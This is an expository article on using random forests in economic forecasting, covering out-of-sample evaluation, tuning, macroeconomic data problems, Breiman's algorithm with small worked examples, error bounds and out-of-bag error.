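# Random forests for economic prediction: the algorithm, its default settings and out-of-sample evaluation

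## Prediction problems in economics

A random forest predicts an outcome by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a randomly resampled version of the data. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001. Economists now use forests to forecast inflation, output, unemployment, asset returns and house prices, and to predict rare events such as bankruptcies. Researchers who propose a new forecasting method also often compare its accuracy with that of a forest. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, calls the forest "a very stubborn benchmark", especially in economics.

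For either use, the researcher must choose the forest's settings, often by accepting the software's defaults, and measure accuracy on data not used to fit it. The choice of settings and the choice of evaluation data both affect the published accuracy. The terms used to discuss these choices come partly from econometrics and partly from machine learning, and most are simple.

### Estimating a coefficient and predicting an outcome

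Much of empirical economics aims to estimate a coefficient. A labor economist who regresses wages on schooling wants to know how much an extra year of school raises pay, and cares about the rest of the equation only because it helps to isolate that effect. In the regression y = βx + ε, the target is β. A forecaster using the same equation wants ŷ, the predicted value of y for a case whose outcome is still unknown, and can accept a poor estimate of β if ŷ is close to the actual outcome.

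*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses rain to illustrate the difference between causal and prediction problems. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain.

Many economic decisions, like the decision to carry an umbrella, depend on a forecast. A central bank's interest rate affects the economy with a delay, so the bank needs to forecast inflation and output, whatever is driving them. A mortgage lender needs a value for a house that has not sold recently, and an investor needs an expected return. Regulators would like warning of a financial crisis. Smith and Álvarez (2025), in *Machine Learning for Applied Economic Analysis*, add bankruptcy, fraud and loan default, which conventional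 models have trouble predicting because they are rare. Causal work also uses prediction. Instrumental-variables estimation, for example, recovers a causal effect by using an outside source of variation in the cause, and its first stage affects the result only through the fitted values it passes to the second.

### Measuring accuracy: the house-price exercise

In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess predicted the logarithm of home values from 150 variables, such as the number of rooms, the base area and the census region. Their data covered owner-occupied homes in the 2011 metropolitan sample of the American Housing Survey. They fitted every method to the same 10,000 randomly chosen homes, the training data. The other 41,808 homes were the test data, which a researcher uses only to report final accuracy.

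For a single home, the squared error is (y − ŷ)², where y is the actual value and ŷ is the predicted value. Averaging it over all homes gives the mean squared error, and the square root of that average is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, which has the same units as the outcome. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so a forecaster who misses inflation by 1, 1 and 4 percentage points has an average miss of 2 points but an RMSE of about 2.4.

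R-squared rescales the squared errors by the variation in the outcome:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here ȳ is the average outcome. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method did no better than predicting the average every time. Regression software prints the in-sample R-squared, which is computed on the training data. The out-of-sample R-squared is computed on the test data and can fall below zero. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the out-of-sample R-squared because it puts errors for different economic variables and forecast horizons on one scale.

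Mullainathan and Spiess compared ordinary least squares, the standard linear regression, with four alternatives. The first was a single regression tree, which repeatedly splits the homes on variables such as the number of bathrooms and predicts each home's value as the mean of its group. The second was the LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The other two were a forest of 700 trees and a weighted average of the tree, the LASSO and the forest.

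| Method | Training R² | Test R² | 95% interval for test R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | 47.3% | 41.7% | 39.7–43.7% |
| Single regression tree | 39.6% | 34.5% | 32.6–36.5% |
| LASSO | 46.0% | 43.3% | 41.5–45.2% |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 45.5% | 43.6–47.5% |
| Weighted average of tree, LASSO and forest | 80.4% | 45.9% | 44.0–47.9% |

The forest is nearly twice as accurate as least squares on the training homes, but its lead on new homes is under four percentage points. Least squares loses 5.6 points between training and test homes, and the forest loses almost 40. These drops are a symptom of overfitting, which happens when a method fits accidents of the training data that do not recur elsewhere. A drop as large as the forest's would normally be a reason to reject a method, but the forest still predicts new homes better than least squares does because of how it averages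 its trees.

The forest's test R-squared is about 9 percent higher than that of least squares, and its typical error is about 3 percent smaller. Because both methods are tested on the same homes, the ratio of their RMSEs is √(0.545/0.583), or about 0.97. This ratio is called a relative RMSE, and a value below 1 favors the method in the numerator. The improvement over least squares is also uneven across the house-value distribution. It is 24, 27 and 18 percent in the three middle fifths, 3.5 percent among the cheapest homes and slightly negative among the most expensive.

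The intervals deserve some care too. They reflect the chance variation that comes from having these particular test homes, for a prediction function that stays fixed. They leave out the variation that a different set of 10,000 training homes would have caused. The forest's interval barely touches that of least squares, while it overlaps the LASSO's considerably, so the evidence for a forest over a penalized linear regression is weaker here. (Overlap does not settle the matter, since the two methods predicted the same homes and their errors probably move together.)

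The exercise also shows why accurate predictions ŷ do not guarantee accurate estimates of β. Mullainathan and Spiess split their sample into ten parts of roughly 5,000 homes and fitted the LASSO to each. Its R-squared hardly changed from part to part, but the variables it used changed a great deal, and every run left out more than half of the available variables. The number of rooms and floor area are correlated, so the LASSO can use either in place of the other, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. The LASSO in the main exercise did not use the number of dining rooms, but this does not imply that dining rooms are unrelated to price.

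### Bias, variance and tuning

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues split a forecast error into three pieces. Write g* for the true relation between the predictors Z and the outcome, g for the best approximation to it that the chosen type of model allows, and ĝ for the version that the researcher actually obtains from the data. Then

$$y - \hat{y} = [g^*(Z) - g(Z)] + [g(Z) - \hat{g}(Z)] + e$$

The first bracket is approximation error. For example, a straight line cannot fit a curve, however much data one has. The second is estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. The last term, e, is the part of the outcome that the predictors do not determine, and no method can reduce it.

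Statisticians often express the same idea as the bias-variance trade-off. Suppose a researcher could draw many training samples and fit the model afresh to each. The expected squared error at a given Z would be

$$E[(y - \hat{g}(Z))^2] = (g^*(Z) - E[\hat{g}(Z)])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}(Z)) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions vary from one training sample to the next. Making a model more flexible usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

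A regression tree with a single split sorts 10,000 homes into two groups and predicts one value for each group. Those two values would hardly change with another sample, but they miss most of what distinguishes one house from another. If the tree keeps splitting until every home is in its own group, its training R-squared is 100 percent, but its prediction for a new home is the value of one other home, which reflects anything unusual about that home. The best depth is somewhere in between and can rarely be determined from theory.

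Depth is an example of a hyperparameter, a setting that the user fixes before the fit. A parameter, by contrast, is a quantity that the fit itself estimates. Smith and Álvarez illustrate this with a penalized regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \tau\,\lVert\beta\rVert$$

The algorithm finds the coefficients β. The user supplies τ, which governs how heavily large coefficients count against the fit.

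Tuning means choosing hyperparameters by comparing prediction errors on validation data, which the researcher keeps out of the fit. Setting aside a validation sample leaves fewer observations for fitting the model, so many researchers use cross-validation instead. *Machine Learning in Economics* (Cameron 2019) describes the procedure for the house prices. It divides the training homes into eight equal groups, or folds. For each candidate setting, it fits the model on seven folds, predicts the eighth, and repeats this until it has predicted every fold. The researcher chooses the setting with the lowest average error and refits the model with it on all 10,000 training homes. The researcher uses the 41,808 test homes only after this refit.

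Mullainathan and Spiess call this last separation a firewall principle, under which no observation used to fit or tune a model may be used to evaluate it. A researcher can easily breach this principle accidentally by looking at the test errors, changing a setting and reporting the new test errors. The test data have then served as validation data, and the reported accuracy will tend to be too high.

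Software packages supply a default value for each hyperparameter that the user leaves blank, so researchers can run a random forest without tuning it. Mullainathan and Spiess point out that convenient packages have made methods such as the forest technically easy to run, and that this raises the risk of naive use. Researchers can keep the package's settings or choose their own, and published comparisons do not all make the same choice.

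### What makes macroeconomic data hard

The housing exercise is an easy case. It randomly splits thousands of homes into training and test sets, and the relation between floor area and price is the same in both. Forecasters of inflation or GDP have far less data.

Most macroeconomic prediction studies, at least for the United States, now start from a shared dataset called FRED-MD. Michael McCracken of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Serena Ng of Columbia University built this monthly panel from FRED, the bank's public database. In *FRED-MD*, McCracken and Ng (2015) give two reasons for building it. Researchers had been assembling such panels by hand, splicing discontinued series and adjusting for changed definitions, so two people who started from the same raw data could end up analyzing different numbers. The main commercial source also barred its customers from redistributing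 the data, while journals increasingly asked authors to post them.

The first version of FRED-MD had 134 series. According to *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for the forecasting package macroforecast, the April 2026 file held 126 series over 807 months, from January 1959 to March 2026. Of these, 31 cover the labor market, 22 cover interest and exchange rates, and 20 cover prices. *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.–Korea Dependence* (2025) describes comparable databases for Canada, the euro area and Korea.

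Monthly data omit GDP, which the US government publishes quarterly. *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) therefore added a quarterly companion with 248 series that begins in 1959. The St. Louis Fed keeps the older monthly files, or vintages, of both databases, so a researcher can test a new method on the same file an earlier paper used and attribute any difference in accuracy to the method.

These panels have many series but few time periods. The August 2023 vintage of FRED-QD, which *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) uses, has 245 series and 258 quarters. Forecasters usually include past values of each series as well, which further increases the number of predictors. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes an exercise with two lags of all 248 series plus 100 trend terms, or nearly 600 predictors for 252 quarters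 of data. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when predictors outnumber observations. The test period in that exercise, 2007 to 2022, has 64 quarters, compared with more than 41,000 test homes in the housing study.

The observations also depend on one another. This month's unemployment rate is close to last month's, so 807 months hold much less information than 807 separately sampled houses. Researchers reduce the dependence, and remove trends, by transforming each series, for example into growth rates. A poor choice of transformation can make forecasts less accurate. The recommended transformation for every price index in FRED-MD is the change in its inflation rate, but McCracken and Ng cite two studies in which treating the inflation rate itself as stable gave better inflation forecasts.

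The relations among economic series also shift over time, which is known as structural change. *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data* (2023) works with two breaks in the FRED-QD data. The first is in early 1984, around the start of the Great Moderation, a long period of unusually steady growth and inflation, and the second is in the third quarter of 2008, during the Great Recession. The analysis stops at the end of 2019 because economists had not settled how to treat the extreme figures of the pandemic. If the second break is real, the sample has fewer than fifty quarters from the post-2008 economy. A forecaster can use the older data and risk learning relations that no longer hold, or drop them and have very little data left to fit a model.

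The last difficulty is a low signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of an outcome divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. If this ratio is S, the highest R-squared that any method can reach is S/(1 + S). A ratio of 1 caps it at 50 percent, and a ratio of 0.1 at about 9 percent. The forest's 45.5 percent on the test homes implies a ratio of at least about 0.8 for house values. The ratio is probably well below that for quarterly growth and much lower still for stock returns, since returns respond largely to news that arrives after the forecast. When the ratio is this low, a flexible method has a lot of noise to overfit.

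### The autoregression as benchmark

An R-squared of 10 percent could be a triumph for stock returns and an embarrassment for house values, so forecasters judge a method against a benchmark, another method that predicts the same outcome over the same test period. In macroeconomics the usual benchmark is the autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

$$y_{t+h} = c + \rho_0 y_t + \rho_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \rho_p y_{t-p} + e_{t+h}$$

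Here h is the forecast horizon, the number of months or quarters ahead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this direct form, which predicts the outcome h periods ahead from what the forecaster knows today, rather than forecasting each period in between. The model has one hyperparameter, p, the number of past values it uses.

The autoregression is simple but often difficult to beat. Inflation and unemployment move slowly, so their recent values contain much of the information that can be used to predict them. If an autoregression has an RMSE of 2.0 percentage points and a forest has an RMSE of 1.8, the forest's relative RMSE is 0.9, and its improvement comes from information that the recent values of the series did not provide. Past stock returns are nearly useless for predicting future returns, so researchers more often compare return forecasts with the historical average.

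That 0.9 would still leave the source of the gain unclear, because a forest that uses a hundred-odd series differs from an autoregression in its data as well as in its ability to fit curves and interactions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore use a second benchmark for what they call the data-rich setting, which adds a few factors to the autoregression. These factors are weighted averages that summarize the common movements of the whole panel. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) describes a close relative of this benchmark, the linear dynamic factor model, as a workhorse for forecasting in policy institutions. Comparing a forest with the factor-based benchmark comes closer to isolating what the forest's flexibility adds.

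An autoregression is a convenient benchmark partly because it has few settings to adjust. Two researchers who fit one to the same data vintage, with the same transformation and the same rule for choosing the lag order p, should get the same forecasts. A random forest has several hyperparameters and a random element, so its accuracy as a benchmark depends on how the researcher sets it up.

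## How Breiman's algorithm builds a forest

Breiman's algorithm builds ordinary regression trees but adds randomness in two places. It fits each tree to a random sample of the observations and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split.

### Growing one tree

Suppose a forecaster has data on six past quarters. For each quarter, the data include the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) and GDP growth over the following year. The numbers are invented, and both rows are in percent.

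| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term spread | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Later growth | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Before any split, the tree predicts the mean, 1.5 percent, for every quarter. The squared errors are 6.25, 2.25, 0.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 13.5.

A split divides the quarters into those with a spread below some cut and those with a spread at or above it, and predicts each group's own mean. The algorithm tries every predictor j and every cut z, and keeps the pair that leaves the smallest total squared error:

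$$\min_{j,\,z}\;\Big[\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}<z}(y_i-\bar y_L)^2+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\ge z}(y_i-\bar y_R)^2\Big]$$

Here ȳ_L and ȳ_R are the mean outcomes of the left and right groups. With one predictor that takes six distinct values, there are only five ways to divide the quarters.

| Cut | Mean growth below | Mean growth above | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
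| 0.25 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 10.50 |
| 1.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 10.80 |

The best split lies between 0 and 0.5 and removes 12 of the 13.5 units of squared error. Any cut in that interval gives the same two groups, and the algorithm breaks the tie by cutting midway between neighboring data points, here at 0.25 (Biau and Scornet, 2015, *A Random Forest Guided Tour*). Only the order of the quarters determines the possible groups, so replacing a positive predictor with its logarithm would leave them unchanged.

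Biau and Scornet state the criterion as the largest drop in variance, which amounts to the same thing. The drop here is (13.5 − 1.5)/6 = 2. A little algebra turns it into

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2=\frac{2\times 4}{36}\times 3^2=2$$

where n_L and n_R are the sizes of the two groups and n is their sum. A good split therefore separates groups whose means are far apart, and the first factor counts against splits that isolate one or two observations.

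The algorithm then splits each group in the same way. Splitting the first two quarters from each other removes their remaining squared error of 0.5. Among the other four, a cut at 0.75 or 1.75 lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.67, while a cut at 1.25 does not lower it. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best immediate split without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later.

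Splitting continues until the tree fits every quarter exactly, unless the node size setting stops it earlier. In Biau and Scornet's description, the algorithm does not split a group that has fewer observations than the node size. With a node size of 5, the example tree stops after one split because its groups have two and four quarters.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write the finished tree as

$$\hat f(Z)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m\,\mathbf 1(Z\in R_m)$$

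where R_1 to R_M are the regions that the splits create, c_m is the mean outcome in region m, and the indicator equals 1 if the case falls in that region and 0 otherwise. In the example, the prediction is −0.5 for a spread below 0.25 and 2.5 for any other spread. They add that predictions from a single tree usually suffer from high variance. If the sample had not contained the two weak quarters, for instance, the tree could not have found the cut at 0.25 at all.

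### From one tree to a forest

A forest of B trees, built from n training observations on p predictors, takes five steps:

1. Draw n observations at random from the training data, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample, in which some observations appear several times and others not at all.
2. Grow a regression tree on the bootstrap sample. Before each split, draw mtry of the p predictors at random and search for the best cut among those predictors only.
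3. Keep splitting until the node size stops the process, and do not prune the tree afterward.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times with fresh random draws.
5. To predict a new case, pass it down every tree and average the B predictions.

When the outcome is a category, such as recession or no recession, each tree predicts a category and the forest's prediction is the most common one.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 on their own make up bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, had introduced five years before the forest. He began with an ideal case. If a forecaster could draw many separate training samples L, fit a predictor φ to each and average the results, then for any case with outcome y

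$$E_L\big[(y-\varphi(x,L))^2\big]\;\ge\;\big(y-E_L[\varphi(x,L)]\big)^2$$

The average squared error of the separate predictors is at least as large as the squared error of their average. If growth is 3 percent and two trees predict 2 and 4 percent, each tree has a squared error of 1, but their average is exactly right. The difference equals the variance of the predictions, so averaging helps most when the method is unstable.

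Forecasters have only one training sample, and bootstrap samples only imitate fresh ones, so the guarantee is weaker. Breiman showed that bagging can make a stable method, such as a linear regression that uses all its variables, slightly less accurate. Trees are unstable, and bagging improved their predictions. On five datasets with numerical outcomes, averaging 25 trees cut the mean squared test error by 21 to 46 percent compared with a single tree. On the Boston house-price data, which has 506 observations, the error fell from 20.0 to 11.6.

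Three bootstrap samples from the six quarters show the mechanism. To keep the arithmetic short, each tree makes just one split.

| Tree | Quarters drawn | Quarters omitted | Best cut | Prediction below cut | Prediction above cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 6 | 0.25 | −0.67 | 2.67 |

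The second sample omits both weak quarters, as about 9 percent of bootstrap samples from these data would, and its tree cuts in a different place. For a new quarter with a spread of 0.6, the three trees predict 2.25, 2.00 and 2.67, and the forest predicts their average, 2.31.

*Random Forests* (2001) added the random choice of predictors in step 2, which has no effect in this example because there is only one predictor. It matters more in a large panel such as FRED-MD. If the term spread is by far the best predictor of growth among 126 series, nearly every bagged tree will split on it first, and the trees will resemble one another. With an mtry of 42, the term spread is a candidate at only about a third of the splits. About two-thirds of the trees therefore split first on another series, perhaps housing permits or a credit spread, and pick up information that the term spread would have crowded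 out. Setting mtry equal to p makes the forest equivalent to bagging.

Others had randomized the choice of predictors before Breiman. Ho, in *Random Decision Forests*, proposed building many trees, each using a random subset of the predictors, and Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, developed the method further. Each of Ho's trees keeps the same subset throughout, while a Breiman tree draws a new one at every split. Yali Amit and Donald Geman had already searched a random selection of features at each split in their 1997 work on recognizing handwritten characters, and Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, credits that work as the start of his ideas.

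Choosing predictors at random reduced the error less than bagging had. In 2001 Breiman compared random forests with bagging on eight regression datasets, using 100 trees in each case. The forest had a lower error on seven datasets and about the same error on the eighth. On the Boston data, the error was 11.4 with bagging and 10.2 with the forest. These forests split on random linear combinations of two predictors, rather than on single predictors as most software does today, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of mtry.

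Growing the trees deep in step 3 makes sense because step 5 averages them. All the trees come from the same random procedure, so their average has the same expected value as any one tree. Averaging can therefore reduce variance but not bias. A deep tree has low bias and high variance, so it forecasts poorly alone but is well suited to averaging.

Step 5 will look familiar to economists, who have long averaged forecasts from different models or from panels of professional forecasters. *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) describes the forest as a forecast combination that gives every tree equal weight.

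### The variance of an average

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the trees are. Let T_1 to T_B be the predictions of B trees for the same case. Each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the B variances and the B(B − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B²:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}T_b\Big)=\frac{B\sigma^2+B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}$$

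Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of σ².

| Number of trees B | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.190 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.109 |
| 500 | 0.301 | 0.102 |
| No limit | 0.300 | 0.100 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between trees and 500 trees, the variance is about 0.301σ². Adding another 4,500 trees would lower it only to 0.3001σ², but reducing the correlation to 0.1 would cut it by about two-thirds. The algorithm chooses predictors at random to reduce this correlation.

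The correlation in the formula measures how the trees' predictions vary together across hypothetical training samples. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in the *Random Forests* chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, warn against confusing it with the similarity of the fitted trees within one forest. Once the training data are fixed, the trees are independent, because each uses its own random draws. The correlation arises because all the trees in a forest share one dataset, so an unusual dataset shifts all their predictions in the same direction. The first term of the formula, ρσ², is the variance due to the training sample. The second is the variance due to the random draws, and it is the only part that more trees can average away.

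Hastie and colleagues measured these quantities in a simulation with 500 training sets of 100 observations each, where the outcome was the scaled sum of 50 independent predictors plus noise. Smaller values of mtry lowered the correlation between trees, while the variance of a single tree changed little over much of the range, so the variance of the forest fell. Its squared bias rose, though, because a tree that must often split on a mediocre predictor fits the true relation less closely. Lowering mtry therefore improves the forest's predictions only while the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

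### Why extra trees do not cause overfitting

Many methods overfit if the user makes them more complex, and a forest of 5,000 trees looks more complex than one of 50. The same independence of the trees explains why it does no harm. Hold the training data fixed and let f_∞(x) be the prediction of a forest with infinitely many trees. Each tree's prediction then varies around f_∞(x) with some variance v(x) that comes purely from the random draws. For a forest of B trees, the expected squared error on a case with outcome y is

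$$E\big[(y-\hat f_B(x))^2\big]=(y-f_\infty(x))^2+\frac{v(x)}{B}$$

where the expectation is over the random draws. The first term does not involve B, and the second shrinks as B grows. Suppose the infinite forest misses growth by 1 percentage point and the individual trees scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected squared error is 5 with a single tree, 1.4 with ten and 1.008 with 500. Every additional tree lowers it, by less each time, and the only cost is computing time. A particular forest of 500 trees can still do worse than a particular forest of 400 by luck.

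Breiman proved in his 2001 paper that as the number of trees grows, the forest's error converges to the error of the infinite forest. He concluded that forests do not overfit, but the theorem does not prove this. Hastie and colleagues accept that adding trees does not cause overfitting, but point out that the infinite forest can itself overfit, since an average of fully grown trees may be too flexible for the data. Convergence therefore does not guarantee a low error. In their comparison on California house prices, forests stabilized at about 200 trees, while gradient boosting kept improving up to 1,000 and ended with a smaller error.

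### Breiman's bounds on the error

Breiman also proved two upper bounds on a forest's error, one for categories and one for numerical outcomes. The first uses the margin of a case, which is the share of trees that vote for the correct category minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong one. If 70 percent of trees vote for a recession in a quarter that does precede one, the margin is 0.4. A negative margin means that the forest is wrong. The average margin over all cases is the strength of the forest, s. With ρ̄ as the average correlation between trees, measured on a version of the margin computed tree by tree, and with s above zero,

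$$\text{share of cases misclassified}\;\le\;\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

The bound falls when the trees become stronger or less correlated. Breiman expected it to be loose, and it was in one of his experiments. He simulated cases in ten categories with 1,000 yes-or-no predictors, each carrying very little information. With ten candidate predictors at each split, a single tree misclassified about 65 percent of cases. A forest of such trees misclassified 3.0 percent of the 4,000 test cases, and even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have misclassified 1.0 percent. The strength was 0.22 and the correlation 0.045, which puts the bound at nearly 90 percent. The bound is useful for showing which way the error moves, but not for estimating its size.

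The bound for numerical outcomes matters more for forecasts of inflation or output. It concerns a forest with unlimited trees:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\text{forest})\;\le\;\bar\rho\;\mathrm{PE}(\text{tree})$$

PE(tree) is the expected squared error of a single tree, averaged over the random draws that produce it. PE(forest) is the expected squared error of the forest. ρ̄ is a weighted correlation between the residuals of two trees, y − T and y − T′, with more weight on trees whose residuals vary more.

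The proof uses the fact that the forest's error on a case is the average of its trees' errors, so its squared error is the average of the products (y − T)(y − T′) over all pairs of trees. Each expected product is a covariance, which equals the correlation of the two residuals times their standard deviations. Averaging over pairs gives ρ̄ times the square of the average standard deviation. That square is at most the average of the squared standard deviations, which is PE(tree), and the bound follows.

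Breiman estimated the tree error, the residual correlation and the forest error on his eight regression datasets. For the Boston data, a single tree's squared error was 26.3 and the residual correlation was 0.45, so the bound, which is their product, is about 11.8. His estimate of the forest's error from the same trees was 11.6. Most of the other datasets were nearly as close. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because ρ̄ is defined so that the forest's error equals ρ̄ times the squared average standard deviation of the trees' errors. The bound and the forest's error therefore differ only to the extent that the trees vary in accuracy.

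The residual correlations in those datasets ran from 0.41 to 0.56, whereas Hastie and colleagues regard 0.05 or lower as typical for the ρ in the variance formula. The two correlations measure different things, because every tree's residual contains the unpredictable part of the outcome, e, which is the same for all trees. If e has variance 1 and each tree adds an independent error with variance 1, the residuals have variance 2 and correlation 0.5. The bound on the forest's error is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, so averaging has removed the trees' own errors and only the noise remains. For a series with a low signal-to-noise ratio, such as stock returns, ρ̄ is likely to be high however different the trees are.

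The theorem requires every tree's average prediction to equal the average outcome, so that no tree predicts systematically too high or too low. Under this condition, the expected product of two trees' residuals is their covariance. The condition can fail badly in economic data. If growth averaged 3 percent in the training years and averages 2 percent in the years the forecaster must predict, nearly all the trees will tend to predict too much growth. Averaging the trees does not reduce an error that they share. Breiman also assumed that the training observations were independent draws from one distribution, and quarterly data are not.

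### Out-of-bag error

Bootstrap sampling has a useful by-product. Each draw misses a given observation with probability 1 − 1/n, and a bootstrap sample makes n independent draws, so the sample omits the observation altogether with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\;\longrightarrow\;e^{-1}\approx 0.368$$

The limit is a good approximation even in small samples. The probability is 33.5 percent for the six quarters of the example and 36.7 percent for 252 quarters of data. Each tree therefore leaves out about 36.8 percent of the observations, and in a forest of 500 trees, each observation is missing from about 184 trees.

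The out-of-bag (OOB) prediction for a training observation is the average prediction of those trees alone. The OOB error is the forest's error when it predicts every training observation in this way. For numerical outcomes,

$$\text{OOB error}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{b\in O_i}T_b(x_i)\Big)^2$$

where O_i is the set of trees whose bootstrap sample omitted observation i, and |O_i| is their number.

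In the three-tree forest, tree 1 is the only one whose sample omitted quarter 4. It predicts 2.25 for that quarter, which had a spread of 1 and actual growth of 3. Tree 2 omitted quarters 1 and 2 and predicts 2 for both, missing by 3 and 2 points. Tree 3 omitted quarters 5 and 6 and predicts 2.67 for both. Quarter 3 appears in all three samples, so it has no OOB prediction, but this problem disappears with more trees. The mean squared OOB error over the other five quarters is 2.82. If all three trees predict all six quarters, including those they used, the mean squared error is 0.42. Most of the difference comes from the two weak quarters, 1 and 2, which were missing from tree 2's sample.

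In-sample error is too low for the same reason, and by a larger margin. In the housing exercise, the forest had an R-squared of 85.1 percent on the training homes because each home's own price had helped determine most of the trees' predictions for it. The OOB error avoids this problem without setting any data aside, and it requires only a single fit of the forest. Hastie and colleagues show that it approaches the leave-one-out cross-validation error as the number of trees grows.

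Breiman's earlier experiments suggested that the OOB error is about as accurate as the error on a test set as large as the training set. It tends to be too high in small forests, because each OOB prediction averages only about a third of the trees. With 100 trees, his OOB error exceeded the test error on six of the eight regression datasets. On the Boston data it was 11.6, against a test error of 10.2. Adding trees reduces this bias, but it does not make the OOB error reliable when neighboring observations resemble each other, as in most economic time series, because a tree trained without one quarter has usually been trained on the quarters on either side of it.

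### A forest forecast as a weighted average of past outcomes

A tree predicts the mean of a group of past outcomes, and a forest averages the trees. The forest's prediction is therefore itself a weighted average of past outcomes. Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, build on this form, which earlier statisticians had worked out:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{c_{ib}\,\mathbf 1\{i\text{ is in the group of }x\text{ in tree }b\}}{N_b(x)}$$

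Here c_ib is the number of times observation i appears in tree b's bootstrap sample, and N_b(x) is the number of draws in the group that the new case x falls into. Each tree gives equal weight to every draw in that group and zero weight to all other draws.

Tree 1 puts the new quarter, which has a spread of 0.6, in a group with two copies of quarter 3 and one copy each of quarters 5 and 6. Tree 2 puts it below the cut, in a group that contains only quarter 3. Tree 3 groups it with one copy of quarter 3 and two copies of quarter 4. Quarters 1 and 2 have no weight in any tree.

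| | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later growth | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| Weight in tree 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2.25 |
| Weight in tree 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Weight in tree 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Weight in the forest | 0.611 | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 2.31 |

A single tree fitted to the original six quarters would give quarters 3 to 6 a weight of 0.25 each and predict 2.5. The forest gives most of the weight to quarter 3, whose spread of 0.5 is the closest to 0.6. A past quarter receives a large weight if it often lands in the same group as the new one, so the forest works like a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar past cases. In a forest, though, the splits determine which cases count as similar. A predictor that the trees rarely split on has little influence on the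 weights, even if the new quarter and a past one differ greatly on it.

As a forecast combination, a forest weights its trees equally, but its weights on past outcomes can still be very uneven. Koster and Krüger used 2015 to 2018 data from a German household survey to predict respondents' 2019 salaries. For a 47-year-old man in financial services, the forest predicted 84,705 euros, compared with an actual salary of 83,279. The prediction used 171 of the many thousands of training observations, and the five largest weights added up to 0.47. Three of those five observations were for the same man in earlier years.

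Macroeconomic observations have dates, so the weights are easier to interpret than the splits in hundreds of trees. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2025) uses the weights to read forecasts as historical analogies. For example, its forest predicted a mild contraction of US GDP in the first quarter of 2025, with heavy weights on the financial crisis of 2008 and the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s.

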